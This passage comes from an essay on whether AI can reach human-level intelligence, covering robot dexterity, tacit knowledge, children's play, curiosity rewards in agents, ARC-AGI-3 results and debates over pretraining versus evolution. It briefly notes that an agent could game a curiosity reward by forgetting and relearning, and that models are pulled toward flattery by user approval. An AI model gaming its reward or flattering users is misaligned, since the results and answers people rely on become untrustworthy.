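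Robots that already work for customers still rely on people to step in when they get stuck. One company using Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders reported, in a post published by Physical Intelligence, that reliability had improved with each generation and that its "remote intervention team" was less fatigued.

### Whether more data keeps helping

The strongest claim that training on human video improves robots' physical skill comes from a company, Dyna Robotics (2026). In August it announced DYNA-2, a model pretrained on a million hours of video from cameras worn by people, with no robot data at that stage. The company says performance rose smoothly as it added video and showed no plateau. With more pretraining but the same task-specific training afterwards, the success rate on precise manufacturing tasks rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%. In another test, 13 minutes of additional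 data were enough for a pair of five-fingered robot hands to twist open a bottle cap.

These results are a company's measurements of a product it sells, but if other laboratories can reproduce them, they count against Brooks, who thought that video alone could not possibly be enough to learn dexterity. Turning a cap requires control of force, and the pretraining data included no touch. He could answer that the final training on the robot supplied what the video lacked, and that handling one kind of bottle is a small part of what a hand can do. Neither reply would explain why success on the manufacturing tasks kept rising as the amount of video increased. Physical Intelligence has also reported that its models become better at learning from human video as they grow.

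Brooks had pointed to a list of challenges by Holson, including hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence published a post called *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, a title that echoes Holson's. The company said it had solved several very difficult manipulation tasks by training its latest model further. Such progress makes "more than ten years" look pessimistic for particular tasks, but Brooks's forecast was about a general-purpose humanoid in profitable use, which none of these results demonstrates.

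Robots still struggle most with contact, whether they are inserting, grasping or loading a dishwasher. Moravec and Brooks would both expect this, but so would someone who blames a shortage of data, because touch is what the data most lacks. A better test would be to give robots good touch sensors and a large supply of recordings from them. If robots then became as good at insertion as at picking out blocks, missing data was the main obstacle. If they were still much worse at insertion, Moravec's explanation would look stronger, since evolution may have given people a design for controlling their hands that engineers have not found.

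### Know-how that nobody can write down

The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks the obstacle is more basic. His book *Turing's Mistake* (Denning 2027) is about tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can't tell a pupil exactly how to play beautifully. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning argues that a computer can work only on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form. He says people don't know how to encode practical know-how, or even what they would have to measure in the body to find it, and he concludes that it cannot be communicated to machines.

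His best evidence is Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which still weren't enough to turn a program into an expert. This is consistent with Dreyfus's view that no set of rules can fully capture bodily skill.

But Cyc's failure shows only that people can't write such knowledge down, and a trained network doesn't need them to. People folded shirts by operating Physical Intelligence's robots by remote control, a computer recorded pictures and motor positions, and training adjusted millions of numbers until the robots could fold shirts too. Nobody gave the robots a rule for where to pinch a crumpled shirt. The know-how is now in those numbers, and the engineers can't put it into words any better than the people who demonstrated it. The violinist's skill must also have a physical form, in her brain and muscles,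 even though she can't describe it.

Denning accepts that neural networks will develop tacit knowledge of their own that people can't understand. That is hard to reconcile with an argument from encoding, because it allows a machine to have know-how that nobody has expressed in symbols. The machine's know-how may always differ from ours, as Denning could reply, but a robot can fold shirts without doing it the way a person does.

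He also argues that a robot without a biological body can't grasp how a musician feels when playing, or how the audience feels when listening. Even if he is right, this would limit the robot's playing only if the feeling affects the sound in a way that the robot can't learn by other means. Brooks identified a more practical difficulty, which is that a learner can pick up only what leaves some trace in its data. A silent video of a violinist barely shows how hard the bow presses on the string. The sound reveals much more, and a robot that could practise and listen to itself might find the right pressure even if no one had ever measured it.

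## Learning through play

Young children spend much of the day on things nobody asked them to do, whereas engineers choose what a robot practises. Some psychologists think this play is a large part of how people come to understand the world. If so, a machine would need something like a childhood, or another way to get whatever a childhood provides.

### What counts as play

Play is easy to recognise in a puppy but hard to define. Many researchers use five criteria from the psychologist Gordon Burghardt, and an activity has to meet all of them. As *Nature play in early childhood education* summarises them, play:

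1. does not contribute to survival in the form it takes, even if it looks useful
2. is voluntary and enjoyable, and happens for its own sake
3. differs from the serious version of the behaviour, for instance by being incomplete or awkward
4. recurs, but not in a fixed form
5. starts when the animal is well fed, warm and safe

Two wrestling puppies meet all five criteria. They bite without doing harm, take turns being on top, and soon start again. A caged bear that paces the same path all day fails the fourth.

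Children usually explore a new toy before they play with it. In the 1960s the psychologist Corinne Hutt gave nursery-school children a metal box with a lever that could ring a bell or sound a buzzer. They examined it intently at first, and relaxed and used it in games only once they knew what it did. Hutt thought that children explore to find out what an object does and play to find out what they can do with it. Practice differs from both because its purpose is to improve, as when a pianist repeats a difficult bar. Play may improve a skill too, but that isn't why the player does it. Studies of children with toys often mix exploration with play, and "curious" machines mostly explore.

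### Animals that miss out on play

Play uses energy and risks injury, as *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* points out, so natural selection should preserve it only if it brings some benefit. According to *Are These Cats Playing?*, the benefits usually proposed are physical training, mental training and learning to get on with others. But *Playing it cool*, a study of young macaques, describes the ultimate benefits of play as still controversial.

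The best experiments are on rats, which chase and wrestle a lot when young. In 1999 van den Berg and colleagues isolated rats during their fourth and fifth weeks, when play is near its peak. As adults, when these rats met an aggressive male on his own territory, they were slow to keep still and submit, which usually ends an attack. Their stress hormones also rose more than normal.

An isolated rat loses all its company, though, not just play. In 2022 Ate Bijlsma and colleagues reduced this problem by putting a clear divider with small holes between young rats, so they could still see, hear and smell each other. After three weeks the rats went back to living together. As adults they had fewer inhibitory connections in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and self-control. The researchers then gave them two levers, one of which gave a reward more often, and swapped the levers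 whenever a rat had clearly found the better one. The rats deprived of play used a simpler strategy than normal rats and got through more swaps.

The evidence from other animals is mixed. In Alaska, Robert and Johanna Fagen found that brown bear cubs that played more were more likely to survive, even after accounting for their physical condition. They could only watch the bears, so some other advantage may explain both the play and the survival. Lynda Sharpe found that wild meerkats that play-fought more when young were no better at winning fights later. Captive otters that often juggled stones were no quicker at getting food out of a puzzle. They also juggled more when they were hungry, which fits badly with Burghardt's fifth criterion.

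### Steps, falls and toys

Play gives a child a great deal of experience. In 2012 the psychologist Karen Adolph and her colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months playing freely in a room. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At six active hours a day, that comes to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls.

These infants wandered along curves, stopped, started and stepped sideways rather than practising in any organised way. In a later experiment by Justine Hoch, Adolph and a colleague, 15-month-olds walked as much in an empty room as in one full of toys, so having space to move seems to have been enough to get them walking.

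Children also explore in ways that suit what they need to find out. In 2007 Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two toys that popped out of the top. For some children, an adult and the child pressed both levers at once, which left it unclear which lever did what. Others saw the levers work separately. The children could then play with this box or a new one. Those who had seen the levers work separately mostly went to the new box, but the others spent more time on the old one.

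Even 11-month-olds do something similar. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) staged events that violated the expectations Spelke calls core knowledge. Infants who saw a toy car seem to pass through a wall tended to bang it on the table afterwards, while those who saw it seem to float tended to drop it.

Teaching can get in the way of this kind of discovery. Bonawitz, Schulz and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy that could do four things. An adult taught some of the children that it squeaked, while others saw the adult make it squeak by accident. The taught children played with the toy for less time and found fewer of its other functions. They may have reasonably assumed that a teacher would have mentioned anything else worth knowing.

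These experiments show that children explore sensibly and learn about the toy in front of them. Whether years of play make a child more intelligent is much harder to test, because nobody can raise one group of children without it. In 2013 Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed the research on pretend play and found that it didn't support strong claims that such play improves creativity, intelligence or problem-solving. In many of the studies, the person testing the children knew which ones had been playing. Play might be one of several ways to develop the same abilities, or clever children might play more.

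### Gopnik on why childhood is long

In the 1890s Karl Groos suggested that animals have a youth so that they can play. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has developed a modern version of this idea. Any learner has to divide its time between exploring, which may turn up something better, and exploiting what it already knows, as when someone chooses between a new restaurant and an old favourite. Gopnik argues that evolution dealt with this by separating the two in time, so that children can explore while adults feed and protect them, and need to rely on what they have learned only later.

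This would explain humans' long, helpless childhood, which is hard to reconcile with Zador's emphasis on inborn skill. Gopnik also notes that New Caledonian crows, which make tools, depend on their parents for much longer than chickens do.

Some experiments suggest that young children are more open-minded than adults. In one, by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues (2014), some blocks made a machine light up. Some participants saw evidence that the machine needed two blocks together. Four- and five-year-olds readily applied this rule to a new set of blocks, but adults tended to assume again that a single block was enough. In another, by Emily Liquin and Gopnik (2022), a block could win or lose stars. Adults soon avoided any block that looked like one that had lost them stars. Children kept trying such blocks and lost more stars, but they were more likely to learn the true rule.

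The adults' habits would usually serve them well, since one cause is often enough to produce an effect and it makes sense to avoid what has hurt you. Childhood seems to provide a time when it is safe to find the exceptions. Engineers can easily give a machine that time. A simulated robot can fall a million times during training without injury, and it doesn't have to do useful work until its developers release it. But a machine may lack the tendency to use the time well.

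### Finding out and passing on

Gopnik thinks language models are the wrong kind of system to do that. She compares them to writing, printing and libraries, which let people pass on what others have found out. Children learn from others too, but they also find out new things by acting on the world and seeing what happens.

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this contrast in 2023. In one problem, someone had to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a teapot with a round base, a stove, and a ruler, which people associate with compasses. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. The best language model, GPT-4, managed about 76%, and a model from 2022 did so less than 10% of the time. The models did better when asked only which objects belonged together.

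GPT-4 was not far behind the 42 children, and it had only a written description of the objects. Choosing the teapot from a list is also easier than noticing one in a kitchen. A later comparison by Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues used pictures of ordinary objects that changed colour, size, number or position. The models, released in 2023 and 2024, could usually identify the kind of change, but they were worse than three- to five-year-olds at identifying exactly how the object had changed and at applying the same change to another object.

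In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the block-and-machine problem and let them choose which objects to test. The models did well when one object was enough to start the machine but badly when it took two. Adults make the same mistake, and the models may have learned it from their training text, most of which adults wrote. The error shrank when the researchers had the models list possible rules and eliminate them one at a time, so better instructions could give models some of a child's open-mindedness.

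None of these experiments tested the models of 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. If the proof is new, the model didn't just pass on what people had already found, so the simplest version of the contrast between passing on and finding out is wrong. But a mathematician can work from what is already on paper, while a child with an unfamiliar toy has to do something to it before having anything to reason about.

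### Curiosity as a reward

Programmers have tried to make machines explore by paying them for surprise. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

The double bars mean that the program squares the difference for each number in the observation and adds up the results. Jürgen Schmidhuber described rewards of this kind in the early 1990s, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues made them popular in 2017 with a version for video games. Once the agent can predict a place well, it gets little reward there and has a reason to go somewhere else. The reward doesn't depend on winning, but Singh and colleagues' work on optimal rewards suggests that rewarding exploration can still help a learner reach other goals.

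The trouble starts when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a maze contains a screen of 1,000 pixels, and each pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction for every pixel is 0.5. Whichever way the pixel turns out, the squared error is 0.25, so the screen always pays 250. A new room might pay 400 on the first visit, but suppose the agent's error there halves each time:

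| Visit | Error in the room | Error at the screen | Progress in the room | Progress at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 250 | – | – |
| 2 | 200 | 250 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 250 | 50 | 0 |

By the second visit, the agent gets more reward from the screen than from the room. An agent that maximizes reward will stay in front of the screen permanently and learn nothing.

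Pathak and colleagues' version avoids some of this by predicting only the features of a scene that help identify which action the agent took, so it can ignore leaves blowing in the wind. But in 2018 Yuri Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent a button that changed the channel at random. The pictures now depended partly on the agent's actions, and agents that could use the button became much slower at finding their way through the maze.

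A better repair is to reward progress. The agent compares its error some time ago with its error now:

r = error(earlier) − error(now)

As the last two columns of the table show, the agent now gets a reward of 200, then 100, then 50 from the room, and none from the screen. Once it has learned all it can about the room, it gets no reward there either.

Measuring progress is harder than measuring error because the agent has to compare its errors in similar situations. If it walks from a difficult room into an easy one, its error falls although it has learned nothing. An agent could also earn the same reward twice by forgetting something and relearning it, a shortcut similar to the reset action in Metoyer's puzzles.

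People seem to have something similar. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that seven- and eight-month-olds were most likely to look away from very predictable or very surprising events. In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues let adults choose freely among four guessing games, one of which was random and so impossible to learn. The players' choices depended partly on how much they had been improving and partly on how often they were right.

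### Robots and agents at play

In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner put a robot dog on a baby's play mat and rewarded it for getting better at prediction. It could turn its head, bash, bite and make sounds. It had a toy it could bite, another it could hit, and a second robot nearby that answered its sounds. At first it moved at random. Later it tried its actions on everything, including trying to bite things it couldn't reach, and then it mainly bit and bashed the right toys. Near the end it mostly made sounds at the other robot. The researchers hadn't programmed this order, but they had chosen the toys and a small set of actions, so the robot had far less to discover than a baby does.

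Burda and colleagues also trained agents with curiosity as the only reward in 54 simulated environments, many of them video games. The agents often did well without seeing the score, and in *Super Mario Bros.* they got through about eleven levels. Dying sends the agent back to the start, which it already knows, while playing well brings new scenery. The agents therefore succeeded partly because the games' designers made sure that skilled players would see interesting new things.

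Plan2Explore, by Ramanan Sekar and colleagues (2020), is closer to Gopnik's idea of exploring first and performing later. Its agent, a simulated body with no task, sought out situations in which several learned models made different predictions about what would happen next. It had little reason to seek out random noise, because the models all come to make the same average prediction about it. When the researchers later gave the agent tasks such as walking, it used what it had learned and did almost as well as an agent rewarded for those tasks all along.

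Other projects have trained machines on human play. Corey Lynch and colleagues at Google recorded about three hours of people playing with objects on a simulated desk, opening drawers and pushing blocks around as they liked. In 2019 they reported that a single program trained on this play succeeded at 18 tasks about 85% of the time, while separate programs trained on demonstrations of each task averaged about 70%. The play-trained program was also better at trying again after a mistake, perhaps because people at play often fumble and recover. In 2018, Ori Ossmy, Adolph and colleagues trained simulated football robots on the winding paths of infants. Over 1,000 matches, these teams consistently beat teams trained on straight lines, circles and squares.

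The football result suggests that the variety of infants' movements is useful in itself. It also shows that a robot can benefit from play without an urge to play, if someone gives it a record of play.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of simple video games that test whether a machine can explore and learn when nobody explains the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, is a nonprofit whose founders include the AI researcher François Chollet. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so a player can rely only on basic expectations, such as that objects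 persist and may bounce. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random for a million steps, to check that luck alone could not get a player past the later levels.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a player who finishes a level in the same number of actions as those people earns full credit. Using fewer actions earns up to 115%, using more earns less than full credit, and failing to finish earns nothing. Later levels count for more.

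People can solve all the games, partly because the Foundation tested each one on people and kept only the games that passed. A given person may not be able to solve every game. Even so, the gap between people and AI was enormous when the test came out in March 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% after the Foundation rescored it in April.

By September the gap had almost closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is the one to use for comparing models, and 99.9% in another setup.

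The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long. OpenAI had complained in July that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly because the official test discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out each company's special settings to keep the comparison fair.

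The standard score is fairer for comparing one company's model with another's, but the adapter score may be fairer for comparing a model with people, since human players keep their own memories. The adapter also cut the cost of running the test from $26,000 to about $19,000.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint, from two Stanford researchers who saw shifting scores as a sign that OpenAI was rerunning tests to find the highest one. An early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6%, which was later changed to 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, for different amounts of reasoning effort. OpenAI seems to have advertised the best of several runs, but the lowest of the top four scores was 98.4%.

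Other companies have since caught up. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so the newer scores should be compared with 99.9%, not 62.7%. Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, released that month, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test of static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games.

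### What a perfect score leaves open

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. In games like those in ARC-AGI-3, people no longer have the advantage over machines that they had in Dubey and colleagues' experiment.

The scoring counts only actions, though, and doesn't limit how long a model can think before each one. A model may need fewer moves than a person but far more computation. Researchers also can't tell from recordings of people's moves what the players were trying to find out. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) therefore collects what players say aloud as they explore, to compare with the models' records.

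It is also unclear how much practice the models had beforehand. The Foundation keeps its official games private, but it suspects that developers' training had already covered puzzles like those in its earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the puzzles' colours, although nobody had given it the numbers. A company could invent thousands of small games and train a model on them. If that is how the scores rose, the models learned to explore by playing games, somewhat as children do, but with games that people had set up for them.

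Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, has said his organisation does not claim Astra has general intelligence. The games are closed worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They contain no screen of random noise for the player to get stuck watching, and nothing changes while the player thinks. The model needs to retain what it learns only until the game ends.

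Each game also has a goal that the player has to discover. Discovering a goal is different from choosing one, as a toddler does when deciding to carry a saucepan up the stairs. Researchers could test whether a model can choose its own goals by leaving it in a rich world with no levels and nothing to win, then checking what it had learned to do. Plan2Explore passed a small version of this test, but its world contained little besides its own simulated body.

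## Repeating evolution or learning from human records

Evolution gave people their bodies, wiring and drives, including the urge to play. An engineer who wanted all of this in a machine could run an artificial evolution to find whatever intelligence requires, rather than build each part by hand. Another option is to train the machine on the writing, pictures and recordings people have left behind, as companies already do with language models.

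### What it would cost to run evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past within a single year. Their calculation has four steps:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10^24 between them. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
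2. Birds, mammals, sea creatures and the rest might raise the total tenfold, to 10^25.
3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To get through a billion years in one, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life.
4. Simulating one neuron in real time takes anywhere from about one to 10^10 operations per second, depending on how much detail matters.

Multiplying these figures gives between 10^34 and 10^44 operations per second. The paper gives 10^31 as the low end, but that doesn't follow from its inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that evolution had used about 10^41 operations in total. A computer running at 10^34 operations per second would perform that many in about four months. Both estimates count neural activity, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

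A million AI chips, roughly what the largest data centres of 2026 hold, can perform about 10^21 operations per second. At that speed even the low estimate would take ten trillion years. But nobody would copy evolution exactly. It was not aiming at intelligence, it spent much of its effort on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could avoid enough of this waste to save many factors of ten, but they couldn't tell whether the number was 5, 10 or 25. With a million chips, the run would take this long:

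| Factors of ten saved | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^13 years | 10^23 years |
| 5 | 100 million years | 10^18 years |
| 10 | 1,000 years | 10^13 years |
| 25 | 30 microseconds | 4 days |

A forecast that ranges from 30 microseconds to far longer than the age of the universe is not very useful. It does rule out repeating evolution step by step, so the time needed depends on the shortcuts.

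The figures also leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. A simple artificial world would add little. If intelligence can only develop in a realistic physical world, though, simulating that world could take far more computation than simulating the brains. Real robots would not need simulated physics, but they would have to operate in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom reckoned that repeating important parts of evolution that way might take millions of years.

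Engineers can copy a trained network in full, a shortcut that lets them keep what each generation learns. When an animal dies, by contrast, nearly everything it learned is lost, and only its genes carry anything forward. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on what AI developers can infer from evolution, gives a rough estimate of this waste. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate treats one adjustment to a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, which is little more than a guess, but the advantage of copying doesn't depend on the exact number.

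### Biased evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, engineers working with foresight should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this assumes intelligence was not very hard to evolve, and that our own existence is poor evidence for that assumption.

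Planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence like ours have no one to observe the failure. Anyone who can look back will therefore find that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether it succeeds on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. One rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is to reason as if you were a random pick from all observers, or from all observers of some kind. Every evolved intelligent observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so under this rule our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Another rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, is to also favour theories on which more observers like you exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are something like 10^1000 times as many planets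 with people like us as there are if it doesn't, so adding this rule favours easy evolution strongly enough to outweigh almost any evidence against it.

The second rule would save the optimists' argument, but it also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Many people will reasonably refuse to use such a rule to settle a question about biology.

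Under the first rule, better evidence comes from animals outside the human line. Human observers could not exist unless intelligence had evolved among their ancestors, but it didn't have to evolve anywhere else. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, can make tools. So getting from a worm to a clever animal probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

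Luck could still have been important at two steps. The worm already had neurons, which may have been very unlikely to evolve. And no other species has made the last step to human-level intelligence, although people may have prevented that by taking over the planet first. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rules out many of the ways it could have been hard.

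Either kind of luck would support the case for a human edge only if engineers needed the same luck. They already have working artificial neurons. But if the lucky step came between apes and people, engineers could face a real difficulty, because nobody knows exactly what changed.

### Bodies that evolve overnight

Small-scale searches are already practical. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, evolved simulated bodies, each with a sphere for a head and cylindrical limbs moved by motors at the joints. They started with 576 different bodies, each with a neural network that began with no skills and learned to cross its terrain by reinforcement learning. The computers then compared bodies in groups of four and added to the population a slightly altered copy of whichever performed best after learning, perhaps with an extra limb or a denser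 one. The new body's network also had to learn from scratch.

An average run covered ten generations and 4,000 bodies, each given five million steps of practice. It took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors. Some populations evolved on flat ground, others on ground with hills, steps and rubble, and others on the same rough ground, where they also had to push a box to a target.

The researchers then took the ten best bodies from each setting and trained their networks from scratch on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies that had evolved with the rough ground and the box did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks, and their advantage grew when the researchers cut practice to a fifth. Since every network started untrained, the difference had to come from the bodies.

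Later generations also learned faster than earlier ones. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had predicted something like this in the 1890s. Slow learning is a disadvantage, so selection favours animals that pick up a useful skill sooner, and over generations the skill appears earlier in life. Here the bodies became steadier and used less energy, which made them easier to control. Unlike Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks, the later generations inherited nothing their parents had learned.

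*Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) reports a similar trend in simulated robots. Over 30 generations, the average speed robots gained by learning to walk rose steadily. The robots also evolved to be large, with a few long limbs. Bigger robots cover more ground with each step, so some of the extra gain may be due to size rather than easier learning.

These results support the view that a good body makes learning easier, and they show that engineers can find such bodies overnight. But Gupta and colleagues gave evolution a lot of help. They required left-right symmetry, supplied the kinds of limb and joint, and wrote the rewards and the learning method. The first generation already did fairly well, which the researchers credited to their choice of building blocks. The experiment also covered only ten generations of walking and pushing, tasks that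 are very far from reasoning.

### Learning rules that people did not write

A search can also look for a better way of learning, which Sutskever suspects people have. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a search. Normally a researcher writes the rule for updating a reinforcement learner, such as the temporal-difference formula for the child at the stove. In this project a second neural network took in the learner's actions and the rewards that followed, and its output determined how the learner changed. The researchers adjusted the second network so that the learners it controlled earned more reward.

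The resulting rule, developed through practice on 57 Atari video games, did better on those games than the leading human-designed rules. It also worked well on games not used in the search, and it improved when the researchers added more varied environments. So a machine can find part of what a programmer, or evolution, would otherwise have to supply.

The search was less open than evolution's, because the researchers had built in the idea that a learner should predict the value of its actions. A search can find only rules that its designers have given it the means to express. An earlier search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, but its designers had deliberately chosen operations that could represent the algorithms they already knew. Nobody has shown that a learning rule discovered in video games would let a machine learn a language from as few words as a child does.

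AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses human records to make an evolutionary search more efficient. A language model that has learned from human code proposes changes to a program, so the changes are much more likely to be useful than random mutations. A separate test then scores each version, and the best ones become the basis for the next round. Google reported that the system had sped up one of the calculations used in training its Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. This modest gain came from the kind of shortcut whose value Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate.

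### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Karpathy doesn't expect anyone to repeat evolution, because nobody knows how. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called pretraining a "crappy evolution", the version that present technology allows. A zebra, like Zador's colt, is born with most of the skill it needs to run. A network with random weights starts with no such skill, and if it learns only by trial and error, it may never produce a success to learn from.

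Karpathy had run into this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on a program meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The program typed and clicked at random, and it earned too few rewards to learn from. Newer programs can do such work because they start from a language model. In a post that MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy described pretraining as one possible solution to this "cold start problem", followed by reinforcement learning.

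He calls the results ghosts because they begin by imitating what people have put on the internet. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, listed the different pressures that shape animals and language models:

| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | surviving and reproducing in a dangerous physical world | predicting human text |
| Dealing with others | forming bonds and alliances, telling friend from enemy | winning users' approval, which encourages flattery |
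| Other tendencies | curiosity, fun and play | guessing what a task rewards |
| Result of failing at a task | possibly death | a lower score |

Karpathy used the last row to explain why language models are so uneven. He argued that an animal has to be passable at everything that might kill it, while a model can be very good at one task and very bad at the next. This argument exaggerates how strict natural selection is, since animals often fail at things and survive. It also suggests a remedy, because developers can train a model on the tasks it does badly. His example, counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", was a well-known weakness of older models.

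### What pretraining leaves out

Patel objected that evolution doesn't pass on much knowledge. Because of the genomic bottleneck, it seems more likely to supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies facts. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that pretraining also produces general problem-solving methods, including the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the instructions. He would like to keep those methods, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects models rely on it too heavily.

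Byrnes rejects the comparison more firmly. He thinks evolution resembles a search over network designs, learning settings and reward functions, which a programmer fixes before training starts. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the program code for a learner and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. In this analogy, the engineers who write the code play the role of evolution.

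Good design and pretraining both make some things easier to learn, but Byrnes argues that this doesn't make design a kind of pretraining. Choosing a convolutional network also strongly affects what it will learn, yet nobody would call an untrained one pretrained. The newborn zebra is a better example for Karpathy, since its wiring works right away. Byrnes would put such skills in the small inherited part of the brain, outside the part that learns.

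Some of this disagreement is about a word, but it affects what we should expect a pretrained model to lack. If Byrnes is right, a network can gain a lot of knowledge from pretraining and still have a worse way of learning than a person does, and still need someone else to choose its rewards. That fits language models fairly well, given how much text they need.

### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, while a real learner acts and finds out what happens. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal,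 he said, no answer is right or wrong, so there is no truth for the model's supposed knowledge to describe.

He also said that a model isn't surprised by what happens next. If a user replies in an unexpected way, the model's weights don't change, whereas an animal would learn from the surprise. Patel answered that models do adjust within a conversation, for instance by trying another approach to a problem when the first one fails, but Sutton wanted a more lasting change.

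Much of the interview was about whether children imitate. Sutton said that babies wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare it safely, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but thought imitation was "a small thing" on top of trial and error. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

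He is probably right that squirrels learn without textbooks, but that doesn't show that a machine has to start the same way. Patel suggested that imitation could give a machine a rough initial ability, which it would then improve through experience. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still useful for getting civilisation going.

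By 2026 Sutton's position was closer to this than his reputation suggests. He and his former student Khurram Javed had founded the company Oak Lab to build machines that keep learning. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other, but that researchers who loved human knowledge had tended to neglect learning. Javed said that developers could pretrain as much as they liked, but he objected that the weights stop changing once people start using the model.

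They think this matters because the world is far bigger than any mind or simulation. A new employee has to learn a client's habits and a colleague's temper, which no training set could have included. At present, a network that keeps learning from one stream of experience tends to lose what it learned earlier. Sutton called the problem "totally curable" and described a partial remedy, in which some weights change much more slowly than others. He was promoting his own company's plan, so other researchers will need to test his claim.

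None of this supports a lasting human advantage. Sutton thinks the reward can be anything, from winning at chess to collecting nuts. He also points out that machines, unlike children, could start with a copy of what another machine has learned.

### Ideas stored in language

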